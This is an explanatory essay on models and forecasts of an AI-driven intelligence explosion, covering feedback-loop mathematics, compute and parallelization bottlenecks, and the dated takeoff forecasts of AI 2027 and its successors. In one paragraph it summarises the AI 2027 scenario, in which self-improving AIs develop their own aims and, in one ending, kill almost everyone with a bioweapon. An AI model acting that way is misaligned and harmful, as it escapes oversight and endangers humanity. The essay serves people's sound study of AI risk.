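Several feedback loops can together produce explosive growth even if none could alone. Suppose progress in software is proportional to A^0.6 B^0.5, where A is the level of software and B is the level of chip technology. Suppose also that progress in chips depends on B and A in the same way. If B stays fixed, the exponent for software is 0.6 and growth slows. If A and B rise together, the exponents add up to 1.1 and both levels become infinite. Johansen and Sornette found the same effect with knowledge and capital.

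*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a general model in which progress in one research sector makes research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if both kinds of feedback together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition for growth to accelerate. It uses a matrix of the quantities that build up over time, such as software efficiency, data and computing power. Each entry is the percentage by which progress in one quantity speeds up when the other rises by 1%. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, is above 1. For the software and chips above, it is 0.6 + 0.5,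 or 1.1.

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation, with numbers chosen to match recent trends in AI progress. When they assumed that AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other research sectors, the model reached a singularity within six years.

The simulation assumes full automation of software research, which AI has not reached, so its result is not a forecast that the singularity will arrive by 2032. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is delegating more and more AI development to AI, but that no system can yet design and build its own successor without people. The simulation's assumption about automation in other sectors is more modest. Because the loops reinforce each other, even a little automation there can strengthen the feedback from software.

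Tasks that AI can't do are a problem for such a model. If people still had to do a tenth of the work, research could speed up at most tenfold, as in Thorstad's bottleneck argument. Davidson and colleagues found that their result still holds if automation spreads to the remaining tasks fast enough. When the human share falls to a hundredth, for example, the limit rises to a hundredfold. The result therefore depends on how quickly AI learns to do the last and probably hardest parts of research.

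### A first measurement

Cunningham and colleagues tried to find out whether AI progress has already become self-sustaining, meaning that it would accelerate without any growth in human labour or computing power. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests of AI. Their condition multiplies three numbers, and the product must exceed 1:

1. **The return to research.** Software efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort, so they set this number at 1.
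2. **The effect of efficiency on ability.** They use 6.5, which means that each doubling of efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points.
3. **The effect of ability on research.** This is the proportional rise in research productivity from one more point on the index.

The third number therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the loop to sustain itself. At that level, doubling software efficiency makes AI capable enough to double research productivity. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, so doubling efficiency raises research productivity by only about 50%. They conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, although the feedback has been getting stronger.

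The gap between 9% and 15% is too small to be reassuring, because the other numbers are so uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, covering every kind of algorithmic improvement, in which efficiency rises tenfold each year. Using that figure and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by its own coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the return to it is lower and the threshold is higher.

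The 9% is a rough estimate based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. Technical workers in one survey thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about four times. People are often poor judges of their own productivity, and writing code faster doesn't speed up research by the same amount. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish better figures, including how much they spend on each part of research and what share of their technical advances came from AI.

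A self-sustaining acceleration may not last. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that process's computing to almost nothing, total efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call these short-lived accelerations growth spurts, and think they are likely because AI will help with some parts of research much more than others. It is probably most useful where people can check an answer easily, such as making existing programs run faster.

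The acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become excellent at improving AI software without becoming much better at other work, so AI research would speed up dramatically while the economy hardly changed. But in a research note published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI abilities, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill write that the evidence for such limits is not overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

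### Waiting for computers

The best-known objection to a software explosion is that AI researchers need computers to test most of their ideas. A large test can use thousands of chips for weeks. If compute stays fixed, a million new researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) expresses this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. When σ is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, for example by designing better experiments. The condition for an explosion is then the same as before, that λ is greater than β.

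When σ is below 1, compute limits research effort. If σ is 0.5 and compute and researchers start out equally important, even infinitely many researchers can only double that effort. An explosion is then possible only if β is negative, meaning ideas get easier to find as technology improves. In that case a fixed group of human researchers could also cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

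To estimate σ, they used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and they looked at how far the companies had shifted from staff to chips in response. This gave a σ of 2.58, so labour and compute seemed to be good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, which replaced total research compute with the number of near-full-size experiments a company could run. As the best models grow, a fixed amount of compute allows fewer of these experiments, because each one needs more. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

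So the same data suggest either that compute is hardly a bottleneck or that it is an almost complete one. There were only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess some of the inputs. They knew of one figure for spending on research compute, OpenAI's in 2024, which was a third of its spending on training, so they applied that ratio to every company and year. A constant error in the ratio would not matter, but they warn that if the true ratio changed much over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

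A later estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, strengthens this worry. It suggests that OpenAI used 90% of its R&D computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs, which makes the ratio of experiments to training nine to one instead of one to three. The two sources may count different things, but if estimates for one company in one year can differ by a factor of 27, nobody can be confident that the ratio was constant across four companies for a decade.

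AI researchers might get around the bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. If they could extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth of full size, they could run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu show that this would be a one-off gain, however large. To sustain an explosion, researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller experiments.

Companies are also unlikely to leave compute fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. If compute is a severe bottleneck, research could still speed up as new chips arrive, but chip production would limit how much.

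### A million researchers at once

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) raises a different objection, which applies even if chips are plentiful. Philip Trammell is head of economics at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. He points out that two factories produce twice as much as one, but two research teams that make the same discovery have produced only one discovery.

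The standard equation allows for some duplicated work through λ, but it assumes that enough researchers could make research go at any speed. With λ at 0.6, about 74 million times as many researchers would do a year's research in ten minutes. Trammell thinks this is implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes with today's tools, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over.

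Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let many researchers divide up a problem and combine their results. Software that coordinates a team of AI agents is an example. Research effort is then limited by the number of researchers or by this technology, whichever is scarcer. There are three possible outcomes:

- The technology improves at least as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, and the explosion happens as in the standard model.
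- It improves more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general. An explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- It improves only fast enough to support exponential growth. Progress may be much faster than before, but it doesn't keep accelerating.

Copies of an AI can start with the same knowledge and share complete records of their experiments, so Trammell expects coordination to improve greatly when they take over from human researchers. But that improvement would happen only once, while the number of researchers would keep growing. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with each other.

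Forty years earlier, Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, had taken nearly the opposite view. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he argued that a machine with n times the capacity would be much more than n times as productive, because all its parts could share what they knew in complete detail, whereas human scientists have to put their ideas into words. He thought that two experts would achieve more if their knowledge were combined in one head than if they worked together in the same room. In the standard equation, this would make λ greater than 1.

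Solomonoff's argument holds for coordination, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others however well the researchers communicate. Part of a training run is also sequential, because each calculation needs the result of the one before. Nobody has measured how much this matters. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. If a thousand agents do little better than a hundred, researchers could test whether better coordination tools make the additional agents more useful.

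Trammell still thinks that automating research would probably lead to a technological explosion. He mainly argues against inferring its date from historical growth rates, as economists do when they estimate λ/β.

### Faster than exponential but never infinite

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of using a power of A. He considers the more general equation dA/dt = f(A), in which the rate of progress can be any function of ability.

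A small step from A to A + dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up all the steps gives the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity:

T = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If T is finite, there is a singularity. Growth outruns every exponential under a weaker condition, that f(A)/A rises without limit. The function A log A meets this condition, but its T is infinite. It gives the doubly exponential growth that Kurzweil preferred to Moravec's equations. Multiplying it by log(log A) gives triple exponential growth, multiplying again by log(log(log A)) gives quadruple exponential growth, and so on, but A remains finite at every date in all of these cases.

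Ord can imagine AI research following A log A, if each researcher became slightly more productive as their number grew. But he admits that the range between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow in equations of this kind, and that a little duplication of work could push growth out of it.

The Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten had made the basic point earlier, in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, and added that almost nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano replied in a comment that population growth had risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then to 0.1% and 1%. He is right about the history, but those figures alone don't show whether growth was heading for infinity.

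### Once round the loop

Ord's more important argument is that feedback takes time. If a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the howl gets louder in steps so short that people barely notice them. In AI research, each cycle may take months, because a new model has to exist before it can help build the next one.

Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the generation times, meaning how long each round takes. Ord proves that ability reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

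- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a limited time. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher of paradoxes.
- The gains in ability add up to infinity.

Ability stays finite until infinitely many rounds have finished, because a finite number of finite gains has a finite sum. If infinitely many rounds fit into a limited time and their gains add up without limit, ability passes every finite level before that time is up.

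If generation times shrink too slowly, A never becomes infinite at a finite date, however large the gain in each round. Suppose that the rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These times shrink toward zero, but their sum grows without limit. Ord imagines that each round multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A reaches 2, 8 and 2,048, and after the fourth round, just over two years in, it has 620 digits.

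In the second case, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, only slightly less than in the first, and adds just 1/n to A. The infinitely many rounds take about 100 years in total, so A reaches infinity in that time, although it gains less than 15 in the first million rounds. Whether a model has a mathematical singularity is therefore a poor guide to danger, because the first case would overwhelm any society within three years and the second would look harmless for a long time.

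Ord shows that a company could not escape this limit by working on several improvements at once, even if that made progress continuous. If progress today depends on how capable AI was a fixed time ago, growth can be faster than exponential, but it can't reach infinity. Growth can reach infinity only if the delay shrinks toward zero.

### A one-month floor

Solomonoff's 1985 paper contains an early model in which the delay between doublings of computer speed shrinks. In Ord's simplified version, speed doubles every two years while people do the research. Once AI takes over the research, each doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years.

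Solomonoff's original model assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that people spent money at a steady rate on machines that could do the work of computer scientists. He guessed that by 2025, machines equivalent to the whole computer science community would cost $100 million. In the model, spending $10 million a year would lead to infinity in about 11 years, and spending $100 million a year would do so in about four and a half. He warned that such infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, but he thought a hundredfold increase over the 11 years was very likely.

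The table compares Ord's version of the model with and without a minimum doubling time of one month. Such a minimum might exist because engineers need that long to make and install new chips.

| Doubling | Speed afterwards | Time taken without a floor | Finished in month | Time taken with a floor | Finished in month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 24 months | 24 | 24 months | 24 |
| 2nd | 4 | 12 months | 36 | 12 months | 36 |
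| 3rd | 8 | 6 months | 42 | 6 months | 42 |
| 4th | 16 | 3 months | 45 | 3 months | 45 |
| 5th | 32 | 1.5 months | 46.5 | 1.5 months | 46.5 |
| 6th | 64 | 3 weeks | 47.25 | 1 month | 47.5 |
| 10th | 1,024 | 34 hours | 47.95 | 1 month | 51.5 |
| 18th | 262,144 | 8 minutes | Just before 48 | 1 month | 59.5 |

The floor makes no difference until the sixth doubling. From then on, speed doubles every month, an exponential growth rate of about 4,000-fold a year. At the end of year 4, when speed in the original model becomes infinite, speed in the model with a floor is 64 times its starting value. A year later it is more than 260,000 times that value. The floor removes the singularity, but it probably wouldn't make year 5 much easier to live through.

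A floor on the length of each round leads to exponential growth only if every round multiplies ability by the same amount. If the gains grow with each round, growth can remain faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. Ord therefore considers this middle kind of growth the normal result of a strong feedback loop, although it can't happen in the standard equation.

He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. An AI can rewrite the software that organises its own work in seconds, but the improvements will soon run out if the underlying model never changes.

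If the generation time has a floor, the six-year result no longer ends in infinity, but much of the growth before that point may still happen. With the milder exponent of 1.1 in the earlier table, each doubling takes at least a month until efficiency has risen about a billionfold. Some other limit would probably stop progress long before then.

### The phases of an explosion

Ord combines a floor on generation time with a ceiling on ability, and describes how an intelligence explosion might unfold:

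- **Phase 0:** People do the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
- **Phase 1:** AI takes over more and more of the work and generation times fall. The growth rate climbs, so growth is faster than exponential.
- **Phase 2:** Research is fully automatic and generation times can't fall much further. Growth is exponential again, but at the pace of machines.
- **Phase 3:** Ability approaches a ceiling, and growth slows and eventually stops.

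An intelligence explosion might level off well below the greatest possible intelligence. Silicon chips and neural networks may each have limits that other technologies don't, and an AI can't learn skills without suitable data. Two explosions might therefore end at very different levels.

Some measures of ability could even reach infinity without anything strange happening. If an AI stopped making mistakes on a certain kind of task, the average time between its mistakes would become infinite, but the share of tasks it completed correctly would only reach 100%. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, has a similar weakness. Such a singularity comes from the way people describe the event, like the jump in longitude at the North Pole.

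A short run of figures also can't show whether growth is heading for infinity. If monthly growth rises from 10% to 20% to 30%, the standard equation implies that ability will become infinite at a finite date. But if the growth rate just keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, ability never becomes infinite. Measurements like those of Cunningham and colleagues therefore provide some evidence about what is happening now, but can't establish how it will end. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, which would show how quickly the feedback loop was speeding up.

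He also warns that slower forms of growth could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster and then never accelerated it again, each year would bring as much progress as a decade of human research. Growth would follow the same kind of curve as before, without a singularity or explosion. But governments and safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance unless their own work sped up too. A company three months behind its rival would be two and a half years behind at the earlier pace of research, so a small lead could become decisive.

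## AI 2027 and its successors: takeoff forecasts with dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known attempt to put dates on a takeoff, is a story that describes month by month how AI might go from writing all of a company's software to superintelligence within a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. He and his co-authors thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later.

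Eli Lifland, another co-author, summarizes the plot in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, from AXRP. Through 2025 and 2026, AI gets better at programming and begins to speed up AI research. Early in 2027 it has almost automated programming at the leading American company, and China steals the model. The company's AIs improve themselves for the rest of the year and show signs of having their own aims. A committee of officials and executives then votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the race continues, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and makes its AI safe, partly by luck. Lifland says the team also tried to write an ending in which people spent much longer on safety, but could not make the politics realistic.

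### From coder to superintelligence in nine months

The takeoff starts with a superhuman coder. This is an AI that does as much programming as a company would if all its programmers were as good as its best one, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies each. Three more milestones follow in the scenario:

| Milestone | Date | Speed of AI research | Human research needed since the last milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
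| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 times | |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 times | About 4 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 times | About 19 years |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 times | About 95 years |

The speeds compare progress in AI software with what people would achieve without help from AI. The last column gives an estimate of how long people would need, also without AI, to get from one milestone to the next.

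The forecasters converted these years into months by dividing them by the speed of research, which rises along the way. If the speed climbs smoothly from 5 to 25 times the human rate, four years of human research take about five months. The next 19 years' worth take about three and a half months, and the last 95 about two. In total, nearly 120 years of research take ten or eleven months, close to the nine in the story. At half these speeds, the same research would take almost two years. Nobody had observed an AI at any of these levels, so the forecasters had to rely on judgement for both the speeds and the amounts of research.

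### A time horizon that reaches infinity

The forecasters relied heavily on METR's time horizon to estimate when the superhuman coder would arrive. METR measures the difficulty of a software task by how long a skilled person takes to do it, not how long the AI takes. AIs usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. METR fits an S-shaped curve to an AI's success rate at different task lengths, and the AI's 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Its 80% horizon is shorter because the AI must succeed more often.

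Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest, at about five hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.5's successor reached about 12 hours within weeks of her prediction. But the 95% interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the new model properly.

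AI 2027's forecast gave exponential growth, in which the horizon never becomes infinite, a weight of 45%. Slower growth got 10%, and growth with shorter and shorter doublings the remaining 45%. Suppose the first doubling takes a time d, and each later one takes a fraction q of the time before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into

T = d / (1 − q)

With a first doubling of five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. If each is only 1% shorter, it takes 500 months, or nearly 42 years. Yet after five doublings the two curves are only four months apart, a gap that is easily lost in measurements as noisy as METR's. (The forecast itself counted doublings in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The calendar date therefore also depended on how fast companies added chips and researchers.)

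In his interview, Lifland gives two reasons for expecting an infinite horizon eventually. First, if an AI becomes better than the best people at software tasks of every length, its success rate won't fall below 50% at any length. Second, as tasks get longer, each further increase in length may require fewer new skills. An AI that can plan, notice its mistakes and recover from them well enough to finish a 100-year project probably needs to learn little more for a 500-year one, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks takes many separate skills. Neither reason establishes when the horizon would become infinite. Lifland set the shape of the curve mainly by judging how hard various jumps would be, with some weight on fitting past data.

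Ord argues that even an infinite horizon would mean only perfect reliability on one kind of task, not unlimited intelligence. If an AI has a 10% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of human work it replaces, its 50% horizon is about 6.6 hours, and it completes 90% of one-hour tasks. If the mistake rate falls to 0.1%, the horizon rises to 693 hours, but success on one-hour tasks rises only to 99.9%. At a rate of zero, the horizon is infinite and success is 100%, but the AI might still be able to do only what a competent programmer can.

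An AI could have an infinite 50% horizon without being perfect, for example by completing 60% of software tasks at every length. AI 2027 forecasts the steps after the superhuman coder separately, so it doesn't equate an infinite horizon with superintelligence. But the vertical part of the curve contributed to its forecast that the coder would arrive soon.

### The AI Futures Model

On 30 December 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues released a replacement, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*. It uses projections of a leading company's computing power and research staff to estimate how quickly the company's AI improves as AI does more of the research. The forecasters run it thousands of times with different settings to get a spread of dates. They say that data support only some of the settings and that the rest are "intuitive guesses".

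The first stage ends with an automated coder, which could replace a company's whole programming staff but need not be as fast or as cheap as AI 2027's superhuman coder. The model extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizon to the length the forecasters think such a coder would need. It accounts for AI speeding up research, and for growth in chips, investment and staff slowing after a few years.

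**Automating research judgement.** Besides programming, AI research requires choosing which experiments to run and interpreting the results, a skill the forecasters call research taste. The second stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes the human research staff unnecessary. How long this stage takes depends on how good the automated coder's taste already is, how quickly taste improves, and how long researchers wait for computers to run experiments.

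In the third stage, the intelligence explosion, AI does all the research. It surpasses top experts in virtually every cognitive task and then becomes a superintelligence, which in the model means it is twice as far above the best people as they are above the median professional. Progress finally levels off at a ceiling on intelligence.

The third stage speeds up by itself only if research taste improves fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. With Lifland's median settings, it falls slightly short. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, however, the doublings get shorter. New chips can still make superintelligence possible in the slower cases, so the results range from a takeoff lasting months to an intelligence explosion that stalls until more computing power is available.

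Lifland then adjusted the results by hand. The model's median for the automated coder was late 2030, and he moved it to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. He gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085. The model gave a 26% chance that the step from automated coder to superintelligence would take less than one year and a 43% chance that it would take less than three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out robots, chip factories and AI's effect on the wider economy.

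Kokotajlo kept the model's median date of late 2029 for the automated coder but widened the spread around it. He gave a 9% chance that things would go "crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that human-level AI would still not exist in 2050. Changing one setting so that time horizons grew exponentially would have moved his forecast for the coder from 2029 to 2034.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's model also links early dates with fast takeoffs. If companies automate coding soon, that suggests AI needs relatively little extra computing power to gain each new ability, so the later steps should be quick too. Kokotajlo is not sure this is right, because if automation comes late, companies will have enormous numbers of chips by then, and an AI that can automate coding could use all of them at once.

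### Why the dates moved later, then earlier

With Lifland's median settings, AI 2027's own model had put the superhuman coder in January 2027 if doublings of the horizon kept getting shorter, or September 2028 if they did not. The new model put it in December 2031, between three and five years later. AI Futures Project breaks the five-year difference into four parts:

- **About two years** came from expecting less help from AI before it could automate coding. The old model had ignored the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to the superhuman coder.
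- **About one year** came from including the computing power that experiments need.
- **About one year** came from expecting slower growth in chips and staff.
- **About one year** came from new estimates of other settings, including slower progress than expected on the 80% horizon.

Most of the delay therefore came from correcting the model rather than from new observations of AI. The January 2027 date was partly the result of a programming error. Lifland had guessed that the model might have an error like this, and had set his personal median at 2030 before anyone found it.

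AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) soon moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. Kokotajlo had said in December that he would shorten his forecast if benchmarks, and especially time horizons, kept improving at the same pace or faster, and they did, as Cotra's failed prediction shows.

By August the forecasters no longer wanted to rely on time horizons alone, because nobody knew how long a time horizon an automated coder would need. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other measures, the revenue of the leading AI company and coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up programmers). Brendan Halstead, a colleague at the AI Futures Project, now gave forecasts too.

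| Automated coder, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo used the uplift method to forecast an automated coder in May 2028. He estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speedup of about 20 times. The gain above normal speed would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings. He thought it doubled every five months, so the rise would take 21 months.

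Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave him nearly the same date, but the three estimates are not independent evidence because he chose the settings for all of them. AI Futures Project says the team tried not to look at the results while choosing settings, but admits that it may have favoured its existing views without noticing. The uplift figure of two times was a compromise. A METR study had found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, probably an underestimate because keen users of AI were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at four times.

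### A model with eight settings

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, thought the AI Futures Model too complicated and much too sensitive to the time horizon. By his account, the setting that decides whether its doublings get shorter could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, from February 2026, he cut the 33 settings to eight. His main equation adapts Jones's:

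dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α C^ζ S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency (Jones's A), L is human labour only, and C and β mean the same as before. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and computing power. The new element is f, the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the rest, so their share limits the speed-up, as in Thorstad's bottleneck argument.

As computing power and software improve, f rises along an S-curve towards 1 but never reaches it. Kwa also left out research taste and accelerating time horizons. He made these choices to err on the side of slow progress, but they also rule out a singularity from software alone. Once f is close to 1, 1/(1 − f) grows in proportion to S^v, where v measures how quickly better AI leads to more automation. With computing power held fixed, the growth exponent p is 1 − β + αv, which is only about 0.93 even with the fastest values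 in Kwa's ranges.

The median date for 99% automation is nevertheless 2032. In most of Kwa's simulations, companies produce between 300 and 3,000 times as much research by 2035. Growing supplies of chips account for much of the progress that faster forecasts attribute to a self-sustaining loop. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

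That conclusion is stronger than Kwa's evidence, because he describes the model's settings as "basically educated guesses". His ranges imply that effective compute must grow by a factor of between 4.5 and 67 to raise automation from 50% to 73%, and by a factor of between about a thousand and 240 million to raise it from 50% to 99%. Nobody can test the model on the past, since AI automated very little research before 2025. The model roughly agrees with the AI Futures Model, but this is limited support for both because Kwa built one from the other.

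### What the companies have observed

From August to October 2026, a METR team examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team had access to internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative.

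Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports speeds from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

The AI Futures Project responded within a week in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They interpreted METR's figures to mean that AI alone was multiplying the speed of progress by 1.7, which they say is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that speed by November. All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. In August, Lifland and Halstead had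 not expected even an automated coder until 2029 or 2030.

They reached the new date in several ways. Extending the recent growth in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. They also kept only the AI Futures Model simulations that matched METR's estimate, which moved the median to February 2027, three months away. This filtering works well if the model is sound and its usual settings were too slow, but if the model is wrong in some other way, the few matching simulations may be a poor guide to 2027. They looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

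In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) calls METR's report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, because new ideas could become harder to find even if AI doubled the speed of research.

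In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) objects to the last step of the forecast. He argues that METR studied only the automation of AI research. To surpass experts in other fields, an AI may need data that researchers can gather only slowly, and the Anthropic figures have no bearing on that. He also thinks more computing power for experiments, as opposed to training, probably caused part of the acceleration. If so, the feedback from AI is weaker than the forecasters assume.

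Evidence on research taste is also mixed. In August Halstead cited preliminary tests in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks where researchers could check the answer. Three months later, METR tried more open-ended work in an enlarged set of tests, which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AIs to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The AIs also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a good evaluation takes judgement close to what the second stage of the AI Futures Model has to automate, so the evaluation result is evidence against a superhuman AI researcher arriving within months.

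Google DeepMind's experience fits the forecasts less well. In October 2026 the company reported that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal index of AI ability had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

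On 29 November, however, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International) reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. His claim and the October report's could both be true. If ideas keep getting harder to find, AI could add much research effort without speeding up progress. Or the speed-up may have begun after the period the report covered. The report is better evidence for now, because it compares progress with a measured trend, while Kavukcuoglu gave no figure.

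DeepMind's steady index is also a reason not to assume that Anthropic's acceleration is typical. METR's lowest estimate, 1.1 times, would be hard to distinguish from no acceleration. Anthropic may be using AI more effectively than Google, or the two companies may be measuring different things.

### Checkable forecasts and private judgements

Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity in 2045 offers little to check before then except the price of computing. AI 2027 made dozens of predictions about the years before its takeoff. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would move the takeoff to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Later data raised the figure to about 75%. Some predictions failed outright. For example, AI 2027 predicted that China would merge its AI projects and make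 computing power a national priority by mid-2026, but the forecasters saw no sign that it had done so.

The successors also give probabilities for separate milestones, so a forecaster can be right about coding and wrong about superintelligence. Lifland's August forecast for the automated coder has its midpoint in January 2030 but gives a 10% chance that it comes after October 2070, so the midpoint alone leaves out most of what he believes. The dates also assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible. If governments slow AI down, a missed date will not count against the forecast, and people will disagree about how much of the delay governments caused.

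The milestones will also be hard to judge. Kokotajlo and Lifland now say that an automated coder exists if the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than give up AI for coding. No company is likely to face that choice, and one that did might keep its programmers for legal or social reasons. Kokotajlo would prefer a reliable study of coding uplift every six months, which would replace part of this judgement with measurement.

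## Sam Altman's statements that the singularity has begun

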